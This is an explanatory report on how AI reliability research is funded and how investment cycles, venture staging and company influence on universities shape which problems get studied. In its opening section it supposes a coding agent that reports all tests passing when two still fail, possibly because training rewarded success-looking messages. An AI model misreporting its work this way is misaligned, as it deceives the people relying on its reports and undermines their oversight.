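# Funding for AI reliability research and how investment cycles shape which problems get attention

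## What AI reliability research is and who pays for it

AI reliability research is the study of how to make AI outputs correct, predictable and safe to depend on, and how to tell when they are not. Companies, investors, foundations and governments all pay for some of it. Their budgets depend partly on the investment cycle, the rise and later fall in capital flowing into a technology. AI has been in the rising phase since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

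Three failures illustrate what the field covers. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. The judge later fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, and hallucination detection methods flag such statements before or after an answer reaches the user. Here a search of a legal database would have exposed the invented cases, which the airline's lawyers looked for and could not find.

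Another problem is that models can be confident when wrong. Suppose a model answers a hundred medical questions and states 90% confidence in each answer. If about ninety are right, the model is well calibrated, meaning that among answers with stated confidence *p*, a fraction *p* is correct. If only sixty are right, it is overconfident by thirty percentage points. Calibration differs from accuracy, and for some uses it matters more. If a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, a hospital can accept the 95% answers and send the 50% answers to a doctor. Staff can't sort the overconfident model's answers this way, because its right and wrong answers have the same stated confidence.

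The third failure occurs in agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug and run the tests, and it reports that all the tests pass when two still fail. The false report does more damage than the broken code, because the person meant to rely on the report instead of checking each step. Its cause is also harder to identify. The agent may have lost track of the test output, which is an engineering fault, or its training may have rewarded messages that look like success, which comes close to deception.

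### Where reliability and "AI safety" part

Deception is a central concern of AI safety, the broader effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, so the agent's false report belongs to both fields. The invented court case fits AI safety less well. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 researchers to rate areas of "AI reliability and security", which includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend), control (limiting what an untrusted model can do), cybersecurity, and interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings). Rating an area as important meant agreeing that solving it would significantly reduce the risk of a harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. A fake precedent in one injury suit falls far below that threshold. By contrast, oversight and monitoring of agents scored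 4.67 out of 5 for importance among the nine respondents who rated it.

A model can also be reliable but very unsafe, for example if it gives correct, consistent instructions for making a nerve agent. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers ranked second overall in the survey, though few people would call them reliability research in the everyday sense. They received only three ratings, so their exact rank means little.

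This affects any attempt to count the money. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately covered only technical research and left out policy work. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running list of what grant-makers spend on AI safety, includes money for BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses for people entering the field. An engineer at a software company who spends a year reducing the rate of wrong answers in a product is doing reliability research, but the company may well record the salary as product development. A total for "AI safety" can therefore include spending on things other than reliability research, such as courses, and omit reliability research done inside companies.

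### What each payer wants back

AI companies fund reliability research from their own budgets because they want a better product. A business that depends on a model for contracts or code can switch to a competitor when the model fails, and there are now many such businesses. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026. The incentive is strongest for errors that customers notice and weaker when others would benefit without paying, as when a published method helps every rival equally.

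Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies and hope to sell those shares for many times the price, through a stock-market listing or a sale to a larger firm, usually within the ten years or so that a fund lasts. They fund research only as part of a company, so a start-up's reliability research interests them if it makes the company worth more by the time they sell.

Foundations seek a public benefit and expect no money back. Some choose causes partly by neglectedness, meaning how little money or effort a problem already gets. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that even these funders may leave aside some of the slow, difficult problems that companies avoid. Respondents also rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress in each area, and the researchers ranked the areas by multiplying the average answer by the importance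 score. Eight areas came out as highly important but not tractable with that amount of funding, including attempts to understand the mechanisms behind a model's reasoning. A foundation that followed the ranking would pass over those areas because the expected progress was too small.

Governments pay for reliability research to advance policy aims such as national security, industrial strength and the ability to regulate what companies build. The US federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research of every kind in fiscal 2025, according to *AI Startups Raised $242 Billion in One Quarter* (Griffin, 2026). In 2021, a national commission had recommended increasing this spending to $32 billion by 2026.

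### Why the sums do not add up

These payers provide money in different legal forms. A grant pays for a stated piece of work. The funder gets no ownership or repayment, and often requires the researchers to publish. The announced amount may cover one year or five. An equity investment buys shares in a company. Managers can spend the money as they see fit, whether on salaries, advertising or chips, and the investor gets a claim on the company's future value but not on any particular finding. An internal budget is a yearly allocation that managers can raise or cancel, and outsiders seldom see how much goes to each research topic.

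Adding the three together counts the same money more than once. If a start-up raises $50 million and spends $5 million of it on a team that studies hallucinations, the $5 million is already part of the $50 million. The overlap is much larger at the top of the industry. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute (the processing power used to train, run and study models) and related infrastructure. Amazon and Google are among the suppliers. A dollar that an investor pays for Anthropic's shares can be counted again as Anthropic's spending on compute, then as Amazon's revenue, and then as part of the price of an Amazon data centre. Each of those entries is correct, but adding them does not produce a meaningful total.

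### The size of the boom

Griffin, writing on the blog of a firm that sells grant-finding software, reports that investors put $300 billion of venture capital into start-ups in the first quarter of 2026, with 65% going to four companies. Griffin doesn't name a data provider for either number. The $300 billion comes from Crunchbase, a database of start-up funding. The rounds Griffin lists for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Waymo (self-driving cars) add up to $188 billion, which is 63% of that total rather than 65%. KPMG (2026), the accounting network, counted more deals and put the quarter's total at $330.9 billion. By that count, the four companies took 57%, and OpenAI's $122 billion round alone was more than a third of the venture capital invested worldwide that quarter.

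Investment has since slowed. KPMG put the third-quarter total at $170.9 billion, about half the first quarter's. CB Insights counted $698.3 billion over the nine months to September, double the year before, of which $495.5 billion went to AI companies, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). Crunchbase's total for the same months is $679 billion, according to National Law Review's *Q3 2026*. AI's share rose from about 27% in late 2022 to 53% in 2025 and 77% in the first half of 2026, according to World Intellectual Property Organization estimates reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku*.

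Investors spread this money very unevenly. By CB Insights' count, the number of deals fell by 18% even as total funding doubled. The average deal grew from $23 million in 2025 to $49.8 million, while the median rose only from $3 million to $3.4 million. The median is the better guide to what a small company, such as one selling a hallucination detector, can raise. A hot market is a period when venture money is abundant and a new company can expect to raise its next round. Money is abundant in 2026, but it is much less clear whether an ordinary start-up can count on its next round, and National Law Review warns founders against assuming it can.

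Spending on data centres is larger still. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to the company-by-company tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (International Business Times) reports that most of this spending is for AI, though the total also covers other capital projects.

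Financial Express reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, roughly thirteen times as much as in the same months of 2025, but still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October. Its purchase and lease commitments are eleven times that amount, spread over many years.

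Doubts about whether such spending will pay off are already affecting valuations. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). In a Bank of America survey described in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 52% of fund managers expected at least one big data-centre builder to announce a spending cut within six months. This doesn't show that the cycle has turned, but it makes the effect of a downturn on research a practical question.

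Grants for AI safety come to one or two billion dollars a year, compared with these hundreds of billions. Four funders in the *ai safety funder bulletin* gave about $0.5 billion in 2025 and expected to give about $1.7 billion in 2026, with a little double counting between them. The comparison can mislead, because most of the boom's money buys chips, buildings and electricity, whereas a grant of a million dollars can pay several researchers for a year. The grant figures also leave out the reliability work that companies do in-house. Grants are set to more than triple in a year of record investment. One of the four funders, the OpenAI Foundation, gave nothing in 2025 and owes most of its wealth to a stake in OpenAI, so some of the boom's gains do reach safety research through philanthropy.

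### Two questions for the evidence

Griffin is sure that an investment boom changes which problems researchers study, and argues that as researchers leave universities for companies, the field narrows to problems with a commercial return. Totals cannot settle this, because all kinds of reliability research could grow at the same rate during a boom, or all could grow while the slow or unprofitable kinds lost share. Settling it requires evidence about the mix of problems and about what the same people would have worked on without the money.

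A research problem is well defined when there is an agreed statement of success and a test that measures progress towards it. The test is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Funders may prefer well-defined problems because they can see what they are getting for their money. But benchmarks cost money to build, so a problem may also be well defined because somebody had already decided to fund it. Hallucination detection is a good case for distinguishing these two explanations. If definition attracts funding, the money should arrive after the benchmarks, and it should go to detection rather than to vaguer problems of similar importance.

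## How booms change the projects that venture capital will back

Venture funds rarely give a young company all the money it will need. They pay for a year or two of work, then use the results to decide whether to pay for more. Funds like this approach, called staged investment, mainly because it lets them stop. If the early work fails, the fund loses only its first payment.

Staging also exposes the company to financing risk, the risk that a promising project fails because no one will fund its next stage. Investors' willingness to fund it depends partly on the state of the market when the money runs out.

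### A worked example

In a hypothetical comparison, Project A adapts an existing model to an office task. It costs $5 million and has a 60% chance of paying $15 million, so its expected payoff is $9 million and its net value is $4 million. Project B tests a new way of training models to recognise their own mistakes. The first test costs $5 million and has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, the company needs another $20 million, after which the project is worth $100 million. If it fails, the investors stop funding the project.

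Let *q* be the probability that investors will supply the second round after a successful test. Then:

value of B = *q* × 20% × ($100m − $20m) − $5m = *q* × $16m − $5m

If the second round is certain, B is worth $11 million, much more than A. If *q*, the chance that the second round is available, is 40%, B is worth $1.4 million, less than A, although its science and eventual market are the same. B falls behind A once *q* drops below about 56%, and it is not worth starting below about 31%. A needs only one payment, so *q* does not affect its value.

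If the company raised the whole $25 million at the start and spent it all regardless of the test result, B would have an expected loss of $5 million (20% of $100 million, minus $25 million). B is worth funding only because investors can stop after a failed test, but funding it in stages also makes it depend on market conditions when the company needs the rest of the money.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) model this trade-off in *Financing Risk and Innovation*. They conclude that financing risk most harms the most innovative ventures, because investors in those ventures gain most from being able to stop funding them and are least willing to pay up front.

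Their model also explains why sensible investors would refuse a project that deserves funding. A company may need several more rounds of funding, and a buyer will offer less for it if it has no other source of money. So an investor who expects others to stay away expects a lower payoff and stays away too. Having somewhat more money to invest doesn't solve this. In one of the paper's examples, a company needs $5 million every period and investors require a 10% return. The company is safe only if a single investor will dedicate $50 million to it.

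### What happened in earlier venture cycles

If the model is right, investors should back riskier and more original companies when money is abundant. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, had already looked for this pattern among 12,285 US start-ups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2004. They followed each company to the end of 2010. They measured how hot the market was by counting the other start-ups that got their first money in the same quarter.

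A start-up first funded in a busy quarter (the 75th percentile) had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% for one first funded in a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile). Among companies that eventually went public, being funded in the busy quarter instead of the quiet one added $54 million to the value at listing, which averaged $311 million. Riskier investing would produce both more bankruptcies and larger successes, while careless investing could explain only the bankruptcies.

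The successful companies funded in booms were also more inventive by the usual measures. When 10% more start-ups got their first venture funding, those that later went public had about 2% more patents from their first three years and about 1.5% more citations per patent. These figures cover only the 11% of companies in the sample that went public.

New technologies such as the internet attract money and are also risky, so the pattern could still arise because the ideas changed and the money followed. To separate the effect of the money from that of the ideas, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used an instrumental variable, something that shifts the amount of venture money but has no other connection to the start-ups' prospects. They chose the amount that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies and focus little on new technology. But pension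 funds and university endowments tend to allocate money to private equity as a whole, so when buyout funds raise more, venture funds usually do too.

Using only the variation in venture activity that buyout fundraising predicted, they found a similar effect on bankruptcy and an effect on value at listing more than twice as large. The argument depends on buyout fundraising having no other link to the riskiness of start-ups two years later. Cheap credit could provide such a link, though their results held up after they also accounted for current buyout fundraising.

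The same investors took more risk in hot markets than in quiet ones, so an influx of newcomers does not explain the result. Funds that had made at least five investments in the previous two years had larger successes in hot markets than in quiet ones, while for less experienced funds the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

Excluding start-ups that got their first funding during the dot-com boom (1998–2000) cuts the estimated effect on bankruptcy by more than half but barely changes the estimated effect on value at listing.

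Rhodes-Kropf told Mayor in *Radical innovation needs a ‘hot market.’ So now what?* that in a hot market, "everything that would have been funded before gets funded", and more radical projects get money as well. If he is right, a boom could reduce the share of money going to a type of research without reducing the amount.

In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation*, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) studied downturns. They compared venture-backed companies' patents with the rest of the 2.68 million patents issued to US firms between 1976 and 2017, and counted citations up to 2019. Venture-backed companies hold about 3.6% of these patents. Their share falls by 5.6% in recessions, or about 0.2 percentage points.

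That drop is small, but the character of the patents changes more. A patent is more original, by the measure used here, when the earlier patents it cites span more technical fields. Venture-backed patents are 2.2 times as likely as others to rank in the top 1% for originality in normal times, but only 1.7 times as likely in recessions. For closeness to science, measured by citations to academic publications, the figure falls from 2 to 1.6. Nearly all of this decline comes from early-stage companies. The number of early-stage deals falls by about 30% in recessions, while the number of late-stage deals shows no measurable change.

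Two findings suggest that the supply of money is an important cause. Companies that had raised money in the six months before a recession did not show the decline in citations, although they faced the same economy. The industry mix of venture deals also changed little, whereas a fall in demand should have hit consumer goods harder than biotechnology. Individual companies did not become less inventive, so the decline seems to come from which companies investors chose. However, Howell and colleagues studied economy-wide recessions, and AI investment could slump without one.

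Patents are an imperfect proxy for reliability research. Researchers often publish a better test for false statements as a paper with free code, and a company may keep its own method secret. A finding that a popular safeguard does not work can be valuable, but nobody can patent it. Even in the venture data, 40% of the companies that went public had filed no patent in the three years after their first funding. A highly original patent may also describe a system that is less predictable than the one it replaces. These studies are good evidence that abundant money funds more experiments, but they don't show whether any of those experiments concern reliability.

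### Why researchers crowd into the same problems

More experiments can still leave too many people working on the same thing. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows how this happens even when inventors keep the full social value of what they discover.

In a variant of their simplest example, with illustrative values, two researchers can each choose between a problem worth $3 million and one worth $1.5 million. One person working on a problem has a 37.5% chance of solving it, and two people have a 50% chance between them, because they partly duplicate each other's work. If both choose the more valuable problem, the expected total is $1.5 million, or $750,000 each. If they split up, the total rises to about $1.69 million, but the one who moves to the less valuable problem expects only about $560,000, so neither wants to move.

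The second researcher adds $375,000 of expected value to the popular problem and collects $750,000. The other $375,000 comes out of the first researcher's expected winnings. Patents do not correct this, because they reward whoever solves a problem but give nobody a claim on it beforehand.

In the full model the number of researchers is fixed, so each person who joins a crowded field leaves another field short of researchers. A field can be "hot" because its prizes are valuable or because its problems are easy, so the model also predicts too much effort on easy problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani roughly calculate that the best allocation of researchers is worth up to about 20% more than the one competition produces. They argue that the loss can be much larger when researchers move from problem to problem, because competition uses up the good problems too soon.

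Bryan and Lemus model two distortions together: firms race towards easy projects, and they fail to capture the full value of their inventions (abstract on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, 2017). The second distortion applies directly to published reliability research.

### Why late payoffs get less money

Companies may also neglect research because the reward comes too late. This is hard to test because nobody can observe the projects that companies never started. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, found a way to test it using cancer drugs. A trial usually has to show that patients live longer, which is quick when most would die within a year but takes many years when most would survive for a decade. Survival time therefore predicts how long a company must wait before it can sell a drug.

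Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show the difference. A private company paid for a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with localised cancer.

Budish and colleagues matched patient survival to cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients with recurrent cancer, about 6,000 enrolled patients with localised cancer, and only 523 aimed at prevention. Their main estimate, quoted by The Journalist's Resource, is that investment in research and development is 8.7% lower when the five-year survival rate is ten percentage points higher.

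The researchers checked whether early cancers simply offer fewer scientific opportunities by looking at cancers for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival, such as blood-cell counts in leukaemia. Among these cancers, longer survival did not go with less research. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) describes a matching pattern in patients' outcomes. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both more and less deadly leukaemias and lymphomas, while for other cancers the gains were concentrated among the deadliest.

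Publicly funded trials were also skewed towards quick results, but privately funded ones were significantly more so. All six approved drugs or other technologies for preventing cancer had relied on surrogate endpoints or public money. Budish and colleagues estimated that the long delays led to the loss of about 890,000 years of life, worth some $89 billion, among US patients diagnosed in 2003 alone.

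Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* objects that the trial registry behind the study is a non-random subset of a larger one. This is a good reason to distrust the exact counts, but it weakens the surrogate-endpoint result less, unless trials were also selected differently for blood cancers.

How far the finding applies to AI depends on its cause. The study could not separate managers' impatience from the effect of patents, which usually start to run before trials begin. Patent expiry probably matters much less for AI models than for drugs, but a venture fund's ten-year life also imposes a deadline. A benchmark could give reliability researchers earlier results, as blood counts do in leukaemia trials, provided that a good score predicts reliable behaviour in use.

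### Research-first AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The current boom has produced start-ups that put research first and leave products for later, which one would not expect from the short-horizon argument. Investors call them neolabs. In a 2026 report that Sina Finance published in Chinese, the Silicon Valley venture firm Leonis Capital counted 119 of them, with $94.3 billion in funding since 2024. Most had no revenue. The Economist used a much narrower count of 29 companies and $23 billion, according to Singh in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35% of those companies had released anything commercial.

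Some investors are backing alternatives to language models, the technology behind the boom. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that language models cannot plan ahead and will never be truly intelligent. DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn* reports that investors valued his company, AMI Labs, at $3.5 billion when it was a month old and had 12 employees. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reports that Emulate, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, was in talks for up to $700 million to build world models, which simulate how an environment behaves.

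Flapping Airplanes wants to train models with less data. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* put its value at $1.5 billion in January 2026, when it had 11 employees. By October investors valued it at $6 billion, according to Rojas's *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (2026). It still had nothing for sale, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. Discovery Loop, whose founders include Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, uses AI agents to improve its own models, according to UA.News' *Jeff Dean’s AI startup raises $1.2 billion*. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the company has disclosed no products, release dates or business model.

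These companies fit the prediction that investors fund unproven ideas when money is abundant. The comparison with earlier cycles is loose because Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf measured a hot market by the number of companies getting their first funding, whereas in 2026 total funding has risen while the number of deals has fallen. A boom that concentrates money in a few companies may fund fewer separate experiments than one that spreads it across many.

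Drug companies raise money in stages, between recognised milestones such as successive phases of clinical trials. Leonis Capital found nothing equivalent for neolabs, whose valuations depend on who the founders are, who agrees to join and how eager other investors seem. Without an agreed test, investors have less reason to stop funding when the research is failing or to continue when the market falls.

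A very large first round protects a company from such a turn, but its investors give up much of their option to stop funding it. In the worked example, Project B would need to be worth more than $125 million, instead of $100 million, to justify paying for everything at the start. Some founders are worried about later rounds. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford professor who raised $50 million for a company called Inception, told Mint, "It's now or never."

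There are also signs of crowding. Discovery Loop, Periodic Labs and Mirendil all want AI to do scientific research, and The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* describes Mirendil as one of a growing number of labs whose founders left the big AI companies. Experienced researchers are scarce, as in the model by Hopenhayn and Squintani, and they change jobs often. Thinking Machines Lab lost one founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. This doesn't prove that too many people work in these fields, since nobody knows what the neglected alternatives would have yielded.

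The neolabs are weaker evidence of investor patience than they first appear. Leonis Capital argues that a breakthrough in general-purpose AI models can reach paying customers within months, whereas earlier "deep tech" companies needed years of manufacturing and regulatory work. Investors accept not knowing when the discovery will come, but they expect to sell it quickly once it does. Research that needs years of observation, such as a study of whether a model stays dependable as its users and tasks change, is more like cancer prevention, where results also take years to appear.

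Very little of the money has a stated connection to reliability. The table lists ten companies and the funding rounds that they or the press have made public. One of them, NeoCognition, grew out of an AI agent laboratory at Ohio State University. In its launch statement, its chief executive calls today's AI "fundamentally unreliable" at expert work (NeoCognition, 2026).

| Company | Reported funding | Main aim | Source |
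|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $8bn | AI that surpasses humans and is safe | Singh |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2bn | AI that extends human will and judgement | Singh |
| Reflection AI | $2bn | An open-source model | Mint |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2bn | Automated research, starting with AI | UA.News |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.18bn | Training with less data and compute | Mint, Ámbito |
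| AMI Labs | over $1bn | Systems that plan ahead | DT Next |
| Humans& | $480m | AI that helps people collaborate | Mint |
| Periodic Labs | $300m | Automated scientific research | Mint |
| Mirendil | $200m | AI for scientific research | Ámbito |
| NeoCognition | $40m | Agents that become reliable specialists | NeoCognition |

The total is about $16.4 billion, and Safe Superintelligence has almost half of it. If all of that company's money counts as reliability research, reliability's share of the total is about 49%. If none of it does, the share is about 0.2%, all of it from NeoCognition, the only other company that makes reliability its main selling point. The actual share is somewhere in between, because Safe Superintelligence intends to make AI more capable as well as safe. Its founder, Ilya Sutskever, has described the work only as investigating some promising ideas.

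Judging projects by their stated aims also overlooks reliability gained as a by-product. AMI Labs wants robots to cope with unfamiliar situations in homes and streets, and a system that could do so would be more dependable than current ones. However, its investors are funding greater capability, and a more capable system can still be badly calibrated.

NeoCognition's round is small compared with the others but nearly twelve times the median venture deal of 2026. Investors will evidently fund reliability research when reliability would make the product sell. Start-ups that sell hallucination detection make a similar pitch.

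## How company money changes what universities study

Universities produced 68% of the AI papers published in 2024 and companies produced 11.5%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Most of the people who could take up a neglected reliability problem therefore don't need an investor's approval. Company money can still influence which problems they choose, because it affects who stays at a university, which experiments they can afford, which systems they study and what work earns them recognition.

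### How the money reaches research topics

Companies can outbid universities for researchers. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Companies' hiring of AI professors rose eightfold after 2006. When a professor leaves, students also lose someone to supervise work on that professor's topic.

This drain eased early in the current boom. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and Stanford HAI reports that all of the growth went to academia. It also says that industry's share "stayed flat", but Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026), a blog post about the report, says the share fell from 77% to 62.75%. The two accounts agree if the number of industry recruits stayed flat while their share fell, since 77% of 100 graduates and 62.75% of 122 are both about 77. So companies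 hired roughly as many new PhDs in 2024 as in 2022, although investment had risen sharply.

Researchers who stay at a university have far less compute. In image recognition, company models in 2021 had on average 29 times as many parameters (the values that training adjusts) as academic ones. Academic demand for graphics chips on Canada's national research platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only about a fifth of it.

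Tight compute budgets lead university reliability researchers to measure failures more often than they look for the causes. A university team can cheaply count how often an existing model invents a legal citation. To learn whether different training data would have prevented the inventions, the team would have to train comparable models with and without the change, and few universities could pay for that at commercial scale.

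Company models have also become the standard for comparison. Across 20 benchmarks, in areas such as translation and image recognition, companies had the leading model, alone or with a university, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% from 2020. Academics who want to study the best system usually have to study a company's, often without seeing how it works inside. Stanford HAI reports that, of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers offered 45 through an interface that returns answers but hides the model's workings, and did not release the training code for 80. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that this secrecy makes it harder for universities to examine, reproduce or challenge the systems that research now depends on.

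Academics who work on company topics also tend to attract more attention. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) found that papers with a company author received 26.5 citations on average, against 13.6 for other papers. Companies choose popular topics, which explains a little of the gap. Their estimates still imply that company papers receive about 2.1 times as many citations as other papers from the same year with similar topics and numbers of institutions.

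Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the funding acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences to study who paid for each paper rather than who wrote it. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of papers that acknowledged no funder. This may simply be because companies are good at picking strong teams. But universities and grant agencies still rely on citation counts when they hire and fund people, as Houssard (2025) points out in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, so researchers have a career reason to choose work that is likely to be cited.

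Houssard also compared about 9,250 papers that came with code. Purely academic teams covered a wider range of topics than company teams. Mixed teams chose questions closer to those of the companies, and both their papers and their code did better. Working with companies may have changed what the academics chose to study, or academics who already liked those questions may have sought out company partners.

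There is evidence for each of these steps, but it comes from different people and different years. Klinger and colleagues say that their analysis is descriptive and that they assumed, but did not test, that companies' prominence steers the field.

### Where companies lead and where they do not

Critics of industry's role in AI research often treat three claims as one: that companies lead the research, that its topics have narrowed, and that the narrowing does harm. The evidence that companies lead is strong if leading means building the most capable models. Companies made 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In 2025 they made 87 of the 95 notable models, and universities working alone made one.

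Companies' lead in published research is smaller. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry money directly supported fewer papers, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These funding figures are minimums because authors do not always acknowledge a funder.

According to Stanford HAI, 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 came from industry, compared with six for 2024. The later lists may change as citations accumulate. If the fall lasts, it could mean that companies have less influence over academics or that they publish less of what they know. If companies published less, universities would be choosing topics without knowing which reliability problems companies had already tried to solve.

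*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that, for AI papers posted online between 2021 and early 2025, companies and universities also wrote fewer papers together than one would expect. This limits how much joint teams can influence the field. The finding does not show whether company and university research topics are becoming less alike.

### Whether the range of topics has narrowed

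Klinger and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure this. They collected 1.84 million papers posted on the arXiv preprint server by August 2020. To find AI papers outside arXiv's core AI categories, they used the vocabulary of papers in those categories. An algorithm then grouped words that tend to occur together into 750 topics. The researchers discarded 193 of these as too general or too hard to interpret. A paper can belong to several topics, such as medical imaging and neural networks.

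They measured diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly papers are spread over the topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from one another and ignores how many papers each one has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines both ideas:

diversity = sum of *p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ × *d*ᵢⱼ over all pairs of topics

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the two topics' shares of the research, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is large when they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose there are only two topics, each with half the papers, and the distance between them is 0.8. Diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. If one topic grows to 90% of the papers, diversity falls to 0.07. If the shares stay equal but the topics become more alike and the distance drops to 0.2, diversity falls to 0.05.

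Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017 on the balance and Rao-Stirling measures. The Weitzman measure was smoother and levelled off at a different time. A few versions of the calculation showed a decline at the end, but the overall pattern is a plateau. In the five years before the plateau, diversity had risen alongside both deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and company involvement.

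The comparison between companies and universities gave less consistent results. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, and those with company authors were less diverse by every measure. They then compared 188 individual organisations over 2018–2020, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies were narrower by a statistically significant margin in only five of the 18 versions of that comparison. Some of the most prestigious American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft, though the individual estimates are imprecise. These universities also collaborate the most with companies.

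Company researchers concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems, advertising and the efficient use of chips. They did less work than others on health, law and ethics, and AI methods outside deep learning. Within reliability research, companies paid more attention than universities to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail. They paid less attention to statistical methods such as Bayesian inference, which attach probabilities to their conclusions and so are directly relevant to calibration.

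In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) measured originality rather than breadth, scoring a paper as novel when it cited unusual combinations of earlier work. In 2020 the median score of academic teams was 2.8 times that of company teams, but academics who worked with companies lost this advantage.

All of these measurements stop before ChatGPT. For later years, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts topics in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their share of the total rose from under 4% to 19% in three years. The rise coincided with both the investment boom and the arrival of a much better technology, and Khanbayov and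 Kurban do not try to separate the two.

The conferences grew so fast that other subjects gained papers too. Papers without that keyword rose from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025. Some of them probably use a language model without listing it, so the real growth of other work was smaller. Even so, by these figures, language models took a larger share of a growing field, and the total amount of other work did not fall.

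*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares the number of papers on different topics in 2019–2021 and 2022–2024. The five topics that shrank most were all in machine learning. They included fairness theory and classical statistical inference, but also the training of deep networks, so the decline was not limited to alternatives to deep learning. Seven of the ten fastest-growing topics were in computer vision, so researchers were not drawn only to language models.

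Stock phrases can distort measurements based on the wording of papers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares wording across several sciences. Health and life sciences seemed to lose diversity sharply after 2022, but most of the decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases that many biomedical papers share. The paper describes computer science as coalescing around deep learning and generative AI.

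Counts from a single conference can make a topic seem to fade when its researchers have started presenting elsewhere. Language researchers published about 80% of their papers at specialist conferences up to 2020 and 63% in 2025, while the share at general machine-learning conferences rose from 4% to 31%, according to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026).

### Whether narrowing does harm

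Klinger and colleagues give three reasons to value a wide range of approaches. First, if the dominant approach has a serious defect, researchers can switch to another. Second, users have different needs, so a hospital may not be able to accept an opaque system that suits an advertiser. Third, new methods often combine old ones, as when AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with traditional search.

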